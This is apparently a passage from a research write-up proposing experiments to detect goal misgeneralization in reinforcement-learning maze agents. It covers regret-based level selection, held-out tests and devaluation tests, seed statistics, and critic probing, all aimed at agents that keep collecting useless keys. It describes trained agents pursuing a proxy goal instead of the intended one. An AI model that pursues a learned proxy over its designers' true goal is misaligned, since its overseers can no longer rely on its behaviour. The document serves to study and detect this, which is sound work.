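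These results concern an agent that fails to fetch a key it needs. Mead and colleagues did not test whether their agents fetched keys they didn't need, and the new estimate might not detect this. If an agent that collects unneeded keys behaves the same way every time and its critic correctly predicts the resulting return, the prediction never drops, so the estimated regret is zero. In practice, some randomness in the agent's moves would produce small drops, but they might not reflect all the return lost to the detour.

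Another recent approach is to select levels by *learnability*, scored as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of succeeding in the level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, based on earlier findings by Rutherford and others. Learnability seems a poor choice for detecting surplus keys. A mouse that gathers seven useless keys and then eats all the cheese still succeeds, so $p$ is 1 and the score is zero. Mead and colleagues also found that selecting by learnability worked poorly in their maze with a key and a door.

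For the mazes proposed here, the experimenter doesn't have to estimate regret. The level generator already solves each maze to check its label, and that solution gives the exact regret once the agent has played. Choosing levels by regret takes longer than domain randomization, because the agent also has to play mazes it doesn't train on. In Keys and Chests, a training run took about 110 minutes on one GPU instead of 60.

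As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether the newer estimates prevent goal misgeneralization in Keys and Chests, so the evidence for regret-based selection in that maze comes from the 2025 experiments.

### Creating useless levels by editing

If α is zero, the random generator never produces a distinguishing level, and PLR has nothing useful to select. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong one in new situations.

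Editing can get around this if it can turn one kind of level into the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL whose last edit gave the maze either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, with equal probability. The program then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when α was zero, whether regret was exact or estimated.

The coin toss gives half of the edited mazes surplus keys before regret has any effect, so this is less impressive than it may sound. The designer has to know that the number of keys might matter, or at least let the program vary it, but doesn't have to know which number will expose a problem, because the program can find that from the agent's regret.

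Other versions of ACCEL support this reading. In one, the last edit created surplus keys only with probability α. That version could not build up a large family of mazes with surplus keys, because most edits made keys scarce again. It did worse than the main version, which preserved the number of keys.

In the design with closets and cheese, an edit that removes a wall might open a gap into a closet and create a free route, the form of uselessness that the experimenter is saving for the final test. The program should therefore re-solve and relabel every edited maze, and discard any that have a free route.

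The second difficulty is that selecting mazes individually would break up the pairs that keep key positions the same in levels where keys are useful and levels where they are useless. The program might mostly replay mazes where the keys are useless and far away, since long detours produce the most regret. The agent could then learn to avoid distant keys whether or not they help. To prevent this, the program could edit both mazes in a pair the same way, score them by the higher of their two regrets, and replay them together.

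### Hidden usefulness weakens the guarantee

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can see everything that matters about the level. If it can't, even the best policy may have some regret that training can't remove.

Return to the single key that looks the same whether or not it works. Fetching it costs 0.1, and a working key adds 1 to the return. An agent that always fetches the key has a regret of 0.1 in levels where the key doesn't work. One that never fetches it has a regret of 0.9 in levels where it does. If the agent fetches the key with probability $q$, its regrets are

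$$0.9(1-q) \text{ if the key works, and } 0.1q \text{ if it does not.}$$

The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 0.9$. The best policy by this standard therefore fetches useless keys 90% of the time and has a regret of 0.09 in either kind of level.

In the partially observable version of their theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this unavoidable regret. The term is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret in the test levels. If every key in the test is useless, a policy that never fetches keys would have no regret there, so the extra term is 0.09 − 0 = 0.09. The guarantee then allows the agent to fall short by ε + 0.09 in the test, which is almost as much as it would lose by fetching every useless key.

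The unavoidable regret can also affect levels where the agent sees everything. Suppose the agent can see that the key in another maze is useless, and fetching it would add 0.05 regret. Minimizing the worst regret gives the agent no reason to stop fetching that key, because 0.05 is already below the 0.09 it can't avoid elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 refinement by Beukman and others as a way to address this.

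Regret-based selection could waste training time in such an environment by repeatedly replaying mazes in which the agent was merely unlucky. A fairer score would compare the agent with an ideal player that has the same information, as in Alchemy. If that player would also have fetched the useless key, fetching it adds no regret. Without such a score, domain randomization is safer for levels with hidden usefulness, and regret-based selection can be kept for levels where the agent can see whether the keys will help.

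### The reward has to be right in rare levels

Both approaches depend on the reward being correct in the levels meant to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the true goal, though they don't assume that the designer knows the proxy goal. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

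Regret-based selection could make a rare mistake worse. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a reward of 1 for each surplus key, but only in mazes with more than eight keys. Under domain randomization, such mazes might be too rare to have much effect. But a program that solved them using the faulty reward would calculate a very high best return, so an agent that sensibly ignored the surplus keys would appear to have high regret. The program would then replay those mazes until the agent learned to collect the keys.

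The test return could be high despite the error if the test used the same faulty reward. The experimenter should therefore check that the best route picks up no useless keys in some of the mazes the program replays most often.

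## Test for a leftover drive with new kinds of useless resource

The experimenter trains one group of agents with randomized key usefulness and a baseline group with keys that nearly always help, then gives both groups the same test in new mazes. In some of these mazes, keys are useless for a reason neither group has encountered, such as a gap in the closet wall beside the locked door.

### The test, step by step

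1. Freeze the agent by stopping all changes to its network's weights, so that it can't learn during the test.
2. Check that it still fetches keys when it needs them.
3. Run it in matched pairs of mazes that differ only in whether the keys are useful, using the forms of uselessness from training.
4. Run it in matched pairs that use the held-out form.

Training usually produces many saved versions of each agent, and the experimenter needs a rule for choosing one before seeing any test results. Choosing the version that picked up the fewest useless keys would make the training look more successful than it was. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they kept the version of each agent that had earned the highest average reward during training, then tested it on 1,000 episodes. They generated separate levels for training and testing.

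Freezing also lets the experimenter run identical copies of an agent under every condition. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that nobody can do this with a person. The policy picks each move at random from learned probabilities, so two copies may still act differently in the same maze, and every comparison needs repeated runs.

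An agent that ignores all keys would look perfect on this test, so the second step checks that the agent can use keys when they help. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an agent's abilities (what it can do when the situation calls for it) from its dispositions (what it does when its abilities are intact). A standing drive is a disposition, so the experimenter needs to check the agent's abilities first. The experimenter might require at least 90% of the best possible return in new mazes where every key helps, and report separately on agents that fall short.

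The third step uses new pairs built in the same way as the training pairs. If an agent takes 80% of the keys when they are useful and 10% when they are not, the difference must come from their usefulness or from whatever signals it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar in Cheese in the Corner, with 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Their maps revealed "blind spots", cheese positions that an agent handled badly, which an average over unrelated mazes would have hidden.

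Good results in the third step show only that the agent learned the distinctions it trained on. It may have learned a separate rule for each, such as "skip keys that don't fit" and "stop when there are as many keys as closets". None of these rules applies to a gap in the wall, so the agent would keep fetching keys there. Another agent may have learned to check whether a key would get it more cheese. Both would do equally well on the trained forms, and only the fourth step can distinguish them.

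Shah and colleagues' CoinRun result is somewhat encouraging, because agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find it elsewhere. But their test changed only the coin's position, whereas a free route makes a key useless for a new reason.

The experimenter should run the held-out mazes once, after settling everything else. If they adjust the training in response to the result, they need a new held-out form for the next test. They should also run the free-route mazes with all the keys removed. A mouse that still can't reach the cheese through the gap doesn't know how to use the gap, so fetching a key when keys are present would not be evidence of a drive.

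### Let the episode continue after the last reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues end the episode when the mouse opens the last chest it can open, so any later collecting can't be observed. This also gives a mouse that navigates well less time to show a drive than a clumsy one. For example, a mouse that opens its last chest at step 40 loses the remaining 88 of its 128 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their agents for 512 steps in each test, but a new episode starts whenever one ends, so the extra steps don't solve the problem.

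The test should instead run for a fixed number of steps, with separate counts for keys taken before and after the last reward. The later pick-ups are weaker evidence, because a mouse with nothing left to gain may wander over keys by chance. Training episodes should be the same length, or the time after the last reward will be unfamiliar to the mouse.

### What to measure

The first measure is the number of surplus pick-ups, as for the baseline agent. In a maze with a free route, comparing the number of keys with the number of closets doesn't show whether a key is needed, so the experimenter should use the level-solving program to identify useless keys and count how many of them the agent takes.

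A second measure is the number of extra steps the agent spends on useless keys. Suppose the mouse is at square $x$, picks up a useless key at $k$, and then goes to some cheese at $y$. If $d$ is the shortest distance between two squares, the detour costs

$$E = d(x,k) + d(k,y) - d(x,y).$$

If the cheese is 10 steps away and the route through the key takes 14, then $E$ is 4. If the key lies on a shortest path to the cheese, $E$ is zero.

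When the agent picks things up by walking over them, extra steps ($E$) are a better measure than the number of pick-ups, because an accidental pick-up on the way to the cheese adds to the count but not to $E$. When picking something up takes a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, accidents are rarer and the count is more reliable.

The formula doesn't count keys that the agent chases but never reaches, such as those in the on-screen inventory in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter can detect this chasing by comparing how long the agent takes to finish a maze with and without the useless keys.

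The third measure is regret, the return the agent loses. It reflects how much the habit matters for the true goal, but it depends heavily on the discount factor, so two agents that behave identically can have very different regret.

Finally, the experimenter can score the same episodes under the proxy goal, for example by counting 0.9 for each key and 0.1 for each chest. The table compares three invented agents in a maze with ten keys and three chests, without discounting the proxy score.

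| Agent | Surplus keys | Extra steps for keys | Return lost | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the keys it needs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Collects every key first | 7 | 60 | 0.21 | 9.3 |
| Takes one key, then gets lost | 0 | 0 | 2.91 | 0.9 |

The lost agent has by far the worst return, but its low proxy score shows that it isn't pursuing keys either. An agent with a standing drive has a high proxy score and a lower true return.

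### Agents to compare with

Three reference agents help interpret these numbers. A random agent shows how many keys aimless movement picks up in the time available. An optimal solver shows how many keys the maze requires. If several routes earn the best return, the solver should choose the one with the fewest keys. A hard-coded collector, which Barnett suggested, walks to the nearest remaining key until none are left.

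The most informative comparison may be with a copy of the trained agent that can't see the useless keys. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level hit it more often than that, so seeing the coin may still have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues found that their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the agents hit it only by chance.

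In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, one layer of the agent's input shows the keys on the floor, so the experimenter can easily hide the useless keys by erasing them from that layer. The experimenter should also leave these keys out of the inventory, or the agent will see that it has picked something up.

### A score from need to indiscriminate collecting

Shah and colleagues measured how strongly an agent in Tree Gridworld sought trees with a score called *affinity*:

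$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n^{\text{agent}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}.$$

$\rho_n$ is the return over 200 steps with $n$ trees, and the greedy agent always goes for trees. The score used earlier for surplus keys has the same form, but there an agent that takes only the keys it needs scores zero.

Suppose a maze requires three keys, the hard-coded collector takes ten, and the trained agent takes six. The trained agent's score is

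$$a = \frac{6-3}{10-3} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

The trained agent's score of 0.43 means it went 43% of the way from taking only the keys it needs to taking every key. Whether this indicates a drive depends on the random agent's score. If the random agent takes two keys, it scores (2 − 3)/7, or −0.14, so aimless movement is unlikely to explain the trained agent's score. In a longer episode, the random agent might also take six keys and score 0.43, and then the trained agent's score would be no evidence of a drive.

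A trained agent covers more ground than a random one, so it may step on more keys by accident. If a copy of the trained agent that can't see the seven surplus keys takes four keys in total, it scores 0.14. Seeing the surplus keys then accounts for the remaining 0.29.

An overall average can also fail to show when the agent collects too much. Shah and colleagues calculated affinity separately for each number of trees from one to ten, and made trees grow back immediately to keep the number constant. For keys, the experimenter could calculate the score separately for each number of closets still locked. The score should be near zero when no closets are locked.

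Shah and colleagues caution that they placed trees at random for this measurement, whereas an agent normally chops nearby trees first and leaves distant ones. Similarly, the keys left late in an episode tend to be far away, so an agent may ignore them because of the distance even if it still has a drive to collect keys.

### Make the goal worthless instead of the key

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether an animal acts to get a result or out of habit. The animal first learns an action that produces an outcome, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. During the test, the animal can press the lever but gets no food.

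*Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an animal that presses to get the food should now stop, while one that presses out of habit should continue. If the lever delivered food during the test, the animal could learn from experience that pressing no longer leads to anything it wants, and even a habit might then fade.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats learned to press levers for sucrose pellets. One group then received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and came to eat far fewer pellets. A control group received ordinary salt. When the levers no longer delivered pellets, the first group still pressed the correct lever about as often as the control group, with no significant difference (p > 0.40). When the levers delivered pellets again, the first group pressed less than the control group (F(1,18) = 19.31, p < 0.001). The *p*-value is the probability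 of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

Some rats behave differently. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats chose between two levers that had produced different foods. When neither lever delivered food, they pressed less on the one that had produced the food they had just eaten (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001).

The amount of training seems to matter, though not in a simple way. *Predictive representations* associates moderate training with goal-directed pressing and extensive training with habit. But *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation. An experimenter working with mazes should therefore test saved versions of each agent from several points in training.

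An animal may also keep pressing the lever because it still likes the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* includes a check for this. Rats with devalued food visited the food tray at 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for the other rats. The devaluation had therefore worked, even though one group of amphetamine-treated rats kept pressing.

In the maze, fetching a key corresponds to pressing the lever, and the cheese in a closet corresponds to the food. Setting the reward for cheese to zero during the test would not change how a frozen feedforward agent acts, because its policy receives an image of the maze and not the reward. The agent therefore has to learn before the test, in mazes without keys, that the cheese is worthless.

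Suppose the closets always contain yellow cheese and the cheese in the open is white. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. After the main training, make two copies of the agent.
2. Train both a little longer in mazes without keys or closets, where yellow and white cheese lie in the open. Yellow cheese gives no reward to the first copy but still gives the second copy a reward of 1.
3. Freeze both copies and put them in mazes with keys, closets containing yellow cheese, and both colours of cheese in the open.

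If the first copy ignores the loose yellow cheese but fetches as many keys as the second, its key collecting no longer depends on what the keys are for. The second copy is a control, because further training without keys could by itself weaken key collecting. Schulz and Scheuber note that copies that will be trained further should also share the training procedure's running statistics, so the experimenter should save those along with the weights.

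*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* measures the effect of devaluation with an index that suits this comparison. If the second copy fetches eight keys and the first fetches six, the index is

$$\frac{8-6}{8+6} \approx 0.14.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the first copy stopped fetching keys altogether, and a value of 0 would mean that devaluation had no effect.

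Nobody appears to have published a devaluation test of surplus collecting in a deep reinforcement-learning agent, so there are no figures to compare with those for rats. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and goals in synergy*, describe an agent that might suit such a test. Its single policy network produces both habitual and goal-directed actions, and only the goal-directed ones depend on a specified goal. An experimenter could change the goal without further training and compare how many keys the agent takes in each mode.

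Researchers often associate habits with *model-free* learning, in which an agent learns what to do without learning to predict the consequences. PPO, the algorithm behind the agents in Keys and Chests, is model-free. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question whether habits and model-free learning are equivalent, so the experimenter shouldn't assume that a PPO agent will fail the test.

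### Raise the cost of useless keys

Two agents may take the same number of useless keys even though one would go much further out of its way for them. To measure the strength of a drive, the experimenter can place one useless key in each maze and vary the length of the detour needed to reach it. Each maze is paired with another that has the same detour but a useful key. This is a proposed design, and the numbers in the table are invented. They assume that the mouse is 10 steps from a piece of cheese and that the discount factor is 0.99.

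| Extra steps to fetch the key | Return lost if useless | Agent fetches useless key | Agent fetches useful key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 80% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.071 | 50% | 97% |
| 16 | 0.136 | 10% | 95% |

This agent fetches a useless key half of the time when the detour is eight steps, which lowers its return by about 0.07. The experimenter can use that point to compare agents. The last column shows that distance alone doesn't stop the agent, since it still fetches useful keys that are just as far away. If both percentages fell together, the agent might have trouble with distant keys in general.

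The worked example for the level generator accepted useless keys only if fetching one lowered the return by at least 0.1. Only the last row of the table meets that condition, so this agent holds back from collecting useless keys when the loss is in the range it was trained on, but much less when the loss is smaller. A test that included only losses of 0.1 or more would miss the remaining drive.

The agent also has to be able to observe the penalty for each pick-up. Raising a hidden penalty would not change a frozen feedforward agent's behaviour, for the same reason that setting the cheese reward to zero would not.

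### How many seeds and levels a claim of "no drive" needs

More test levels give a better estimate of how one trained agent behaves, but they don't show how often training produces an agent with a drive. That requires more seeds. If none of $n$ independent trials shows the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that takes no useless keys in 500 levels could still take one in up to 0.6% of such levels. For the 256 levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in each test, the limit would be 1.2%.

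The same formula applies to seeds.

| Seeds tested, none showing a drive | Share of training runs that could still produce one |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The experimenter has to define "showing a drive" before the test, for example as taking over 0.5 more surplus keys per maze when the agent can see them than when it can't. The experimenter should average each seed's results across levels before analyzing them further, because 500 levels played by the same agent are not 500 independent tests of the training method.

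For an average difference, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot, with perhaps 10 seeds. The experimenter uses it to estimate the standard deviation $s$ of the difference between seeds, then chooses the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would matter. A standard approximation for the number of seeds that gives an 80% chance of detecting $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level is

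$$n \approx 7.85 \left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If the difference in surplus keys between the visible and invisible conditions has a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting an average difference of 0.5 takes about 71 seeds. Detecting a difference of 1.5 takes about 8, although the approximation gives a slightly low count when there are so few seeds.

The better criterion for concluding that there is no drive is that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below $\Delta$. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because the study may have been too small to find a drive.

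Too few seeds can also produce a difference that isn't real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs, identical except for their seeds, on a simulated running task. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A comparison of two groups of five agents could therefore show less key collecting under randomized usefulness even if the randomization had no effect.

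Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that common statistical tests can misstate the chance of error when the data violate the tests' assumptions. Counts of surplus keys may well violate them, since most agents might take none and a few might take many. The experimenter should therefore report the share of agents that show a drive as well as the average count. At roughly one GPU hour per run, as in the 2025 version of Keys and Chests, training 59 agents with randomized usefulness and 59 baseline agents would take about 118 GPU hours.

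## Work out what a pass or a failure means

An agent that takes seven useless keys has failed the test, but the count doesn't show why it took them. It may have a standing drive to collect keys. It may instead be reacting to a yellow shape, keeping spares as a precaution, looking for novelty because its training rewarded exploration, or getting confused in an unfamiliar maze. More mazes of the same sort won't show which explanation is right, because the agent could take the keys there for any of these reasons.

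Psychologists had the same difficulty with learned helplessness, as Schulz and Scheuber recount. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is the default under prolonged shock, and that an animal with control learns to suppress it. Both theories fitted decades of shock experiments. Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing a brain region in rats while the rats could end their shocks. If the first theory were right, these rats should later have coped as well as others that had had control, but they were as passive as rats that had never had it. The extra runs in the maze should likewise create situations where the explanations lead to different behaviour.

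### Why an agent might take useless keys

| Explanation | Extra run | What the agent does if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Standing drive | Offer spare keys and unfamiliar junk at equal distances, then repeat with door-openers that look different | Takes whatever opens doors and leaves the junk |
| Habit that depends on a sight or place | Add key-shaped ornaments, and empty the squares where keys usually lie | Heads for the ornaments or the empty squares |
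| Reasonable hedging | Let the agent learn, in mazes without keys, that no new closets appear | Takes fewer spare keys |
| Leftover exploration | Scatter unfamiliar junk among the keys | Takes junk as readily as keys |
| Confusion | Add a harmless novelty, such as a new floor pattern, where keys are useful | Misses useful keys as well |

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained sometimes chased the pictures of keys in its own inventory display, so its behaviour depended at least partly on how keys look. To test whether the same is true in the new maze, the experimenter could train a copy of the agent a little longer in mazes where blue discs open the closets and no keys appear. The copy would then enter a maze with a free route, spare discs and old-style keys, where neither object is useful. If it goes for the discs, its drive extends to whatever opens doors. If it goes only for the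 keys, their appearance is probably the trigger.

Failing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal has a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* warns that an animal may keep pressing a lever for devalued food because it is confused, and describes a positive test for habit. In its experiment with sucrose pellets, each lever delivered food only during its own signal. The rats that kept pressing after devaluation still chose the lever that matched the signal, whereas confused rats would have mixed up the levers. An experimenter could similarly train the mouse with round keys on red floors and square keys on grey floors, then check whether the useless keys it takes still match the floor.

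A weak devaluation can also mislead. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that it makes goal-directed actions look like habits. If the copy that should have learned to ignore yellow cheese still walks over to eat it, its key collecting isn't evidence for or against habit.

Hedging is harder to separate from a drive, because a spare key is a sensible precaution when the agent might need it later. Even in a fully visible maze, an agent may not have learned that new closets never appear. The experimenter could give two copies of the agent extra practice in mazes with no keys, where new locked closets appear partway through for one copy and the closets never change for the other. Neither copy can open a closet, so both earn their reward from the loose cheese, and their experience differs only in whether new closets appear. This follows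 Schulz and Scheuber's rule that a control should go through the same history with only the supposed cause removed.

If the first copy then takes fewer spare keys than the second, hedging explains at least some of the collecting. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against hedging, because the extra practice doesn't train the agent's response to keys, and a simple network may not connect that practice to keys.

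Agents can learn to collect keys from exploration bonuses alone, without any task reward. Many training methods use these bonuses, which are small extra rewards for reaching new situations or doing unusual things. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, trained agents only on such bonuses, in a room with keys, balls and boxes in the corners. With two of the four bonuses they compared, the agents were drawn to the objects. One of these two, their own method, rewards actions that rarely have any effect, such as picking something up. In a harder layout, an agent with this bonus fetched a key, entered a locked room and took the ball in 7% of attempts, compared with less than 0.6% for the other three bonuses.

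When Seurin and colleagues restored the task reward and scattered useless objects through a series of rooms, all four methods did worse as the number of objects grew. An experimenter who has used a bonus should therefore continue training a copy of the agent with the bonus set to zero and see whether the surplus collecting decreases.

PPO usually has its own, milder bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its moves somewhat random. Making the frozen agent always choose its most probable move removes this randomness. If the surplus pick-ups disappear, random movement probably caused them, although the experimenter should check that the agent hasn't got stuck.

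Langosco and colleagues offer a formal measure for confusion, based on the comparison of goal-directed and unoptimized models in their definition of goal misgeneralization. They tried it on a small grid. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The measure gave a probability of only 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a route and moved at random when the starting square changed.

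The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In the maze with closets, an experimenter can more simply watch what the mouse does. A confused mouse will retrace its steps and miss useful keys, while a key collector will move efficiently from one useless key to the next.

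Several causes may act at once, so the runs should measure how much each change reduces the collecting. Suppose an agent takes four useless keys per maze. If it takes three when it always chooses its most probable move, and one when the keys also look different, then the keys' appearance accounts for two of the four, and it would be wrong to report a standing drive of four keys per maze.

### Why an agent might leave useless keys alone

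An agent might pass because it takes keys only when they help it reach the cheese. It might instead have a collecting routine that a signal switches on, such as the green lamp, which always matched the locks in training. Tests in which the lamp doesn't match the locks distinguish the two kinds of agent.

| Lamp | Keys | Agent acting for the goal | Agent whose routine the lamp switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
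| Lit | Fit the locks | Fetches them | Fetches them |
| Lit | Fit no lock | Leaves them | Fetches them |
| Dark | Fit the locks | Fetches them | Leaves them |
| Dark | Fit no lock | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Real agents may fall in between. Suppose an agent fetches the keys in 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% of mazes, in the order of the table. Lighting the lamp raises that rate by an average of 75 percentage points (95 − 20 and 80 − 5), while making the keys fit raises it by an average of only 15 (95 − 80 and 20 − 5). The agent's behaviour therefore depends mostly on the lamp.

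If the lamp has always been right in an agent's experience, the agent has some reason to trust it. Running the agent again without a lamp shows whether it can tell from the locks which keys fit. If it fetches only those keys, it has learned to use the locks but lets the lamp override them. If it fetches every key, or none, it never learned to use the locks. Both kinds of agent are risky if anything other than a key's usefulness can light the lamp.

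Experiments with rats suggest a way to weaken such a routine. In the second experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, the lever for one signal delivered food during every presentation of that signal, while the lever for the other did so during only half. After the food lost its value, the rats pressed less during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. A lamp that is sometimes wrong in training might likewise lead the mouse to check the locks, though this is only an analogy.

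Passing the devaluation test is similarly ambiguous. *Predictive representations* points out that early devaluation experiments changed only the rewards, so an animal could have passed them without planning. It could have combined the current value of each situation with a stored map of which situations tend to follow which. An agent with such a map would stop fetching keys once the cheese behind the doors became worthless. But if walls blocked the doors, the map would be out of date, and the agent might keep fetching keys until it learned a new map.

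Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turn blocking into a measurement. Their *strategic link score* is the drop in the probability of an earlier decision when a later one becomes unavailable:

$$\text{link} = P(\text{fetch key}) - P(\text{fetch key} \mid \text{door blocked}).$$

One experiment used a maze where a key slightly off the path opens the door to a shortcut. Fetching the key stopped being the best plan when the door was blocked, but not when an unrelated move was blocked.

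They also show why we can't infer the reason for an action from success under ordinary conditions. In a two-step example, the same two actions are optimal under two different rewards. The first action is like fetching a key, and the second is like opening a door. Under one reward, the key earns 0.5 and the door earns 2.5. Under the other, each earns 1.5. A planner optimizing either reward takes the key and then opens the door, for a total of 3. If the door is unavailable, the first planner no longer takes the key but the second still does, so their link scores are 1 and 0.

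Hüyük and Doshi-Velez calculate the score by planning again under each restriction. A frozen network doesn't replan this way, so the experimenter has to make the obstacle visible in the maze. If the mouse fetches the key in 95% of open mazes and 10% of blocked ones, the score is 0.85. The obstacle should be a type that never appeared in training, because otherwise the mouse may have learned to skip keys when it sees that obstacle.

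Even an agent that passes all these runs could have a drive that some other condition triggers. For any finite set of test mazes, there is a policy that scores perfectly by taking only the keys it needs in those mazes, but collects every key elsewhere. The confidence limits from the previous section don't rule out such a policy, because they apply only to mazes from the same generator as the test mazes. Even if that generator produces the trigger in one maze in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 test mazes will contain it. If the generator never produces the trigger, testing more of its mazes won't reveal the drive.

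Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's behaviour on one test only partly predicts its behaviour on another. They measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one, and a yellow gem to a red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. One of their 512 agents trained on a white line did worse than a random agent when both lines in the test were pure red, green or blue.

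An experimenter can still reduce the chance of missing a drive by searching for mazes that trigger it. A program could repeatedly edit the test mazes and keep those where the agent takes the largest number of useless keys, much as ACCEL keeps mazes with high regret. A long search that finds no trigger is better evidence that the drive is absent than a pass on a fixed list of mazes, but it covers only the changes the program can make.

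### Looking for a "value of keys" in the network

Checking how highly the network's critic values keys wouldn't avoid this limit, because the policy may not follow the critic's estimates. In CoinRun, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained walked through the permeable wall all 114 times it got there, whereas an agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed just in front of it. The critic's value for keys, whether high or low, therefore wouldn't show whether the policy seeks them.

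In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that such differences are systematic. They compared agents whose policy (the "actor") and critic share part of a network with agents that use two separate networks. In PPO agents trained on Procgen games, separating the networks reduced the information about which training level the agent was in by 20% in the policy's network and raised it by 35% in the critic's. The critic's value for keys in familiar mazes might therefore partly reflect its memory of those mazes, so the measurement should use new ones.

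Separation also increased the information about value by 37% in the policy network and 41% in the critic. A policy network can therefore contain something like a value of keys, but this measure doesn't show whether the policy uses it. Garcin and colleagues also found that, during training, the critic biases the policy's updates and affects what data the agent collects, so a mistaken value for keys could help create a habit that the policy later keeps by itself.

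The most direct recent measurements of how a critic values resources come from Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat and drink. They then changed one part of an observation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. For keys, the equivalent would be

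$$\Delta(n) = V(\text{key}, n) - V(\text{no key}, n),$$

where $n$ is the number of closets still locked. A critic that tracks need should give a clearly positive Δ when a closet is locked and a Δ near zero when none is.

The Crafter critic tracked the agent's needs in most cases. In 82% of 9,473 situations, visible water raised the critic's value estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and the result for food was similar. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and the critic's estimate was highest for the combination of the two in 96% of 3,483 situations. These results count against the idea that a critic must learn a fixed value for each object.

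The same critic also treated a full inventory as a sign that few rewards remained, which is usually true because Crafter rewards each achievement only once. In 89% of 10,000 comparisons, replacing an inventory from early in an episode with a later one lowered the value estimate in both early and late scenes. A critic like this might assign a negative value to holding a key because agents tend to hold keys late in an episode. Abundant resources caused a related problem. With stone in view, the critic usually gave a lower estimate when the agent held a wood pickaxe, even though the agent needs one to collect stone. Surplus keys are abundant too, so the method may work poorly on them.

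These results come from one training run. Crafter also gives a reward the first time the agent collects each of many materials, so those materials aren't resources in the sense used here. Naderi and colleagues examined the critic's estimates, but not whether the policy gathered less water when it needed none.

In preliminary work on Craftax, a related game, a researcher looked for goals in the policy itself. The researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights, then used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to predict which item the agent would gather next. The probes were accurate, but probes trained only on the agent's observations were also accurate. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found didn't make the agent pursue other items.

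Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for coal, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do about as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Moving two sets at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both targets. The researcher took this to mean that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes for particular goals, but no long-range planning that could be redirected to a new goal.

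If a key-collecting agent works like this, it may contain no single number for the value of keys. An experimenter would instead look for a small set of weights that makes the agent approach keys. They could train a copy of the agent until it stops taking useless keys, then transfer the weights that changed most into the original. If the original stops taking useful keys as well, those weights control key collecting in general rather than the agent's judgement of whether it needs them.

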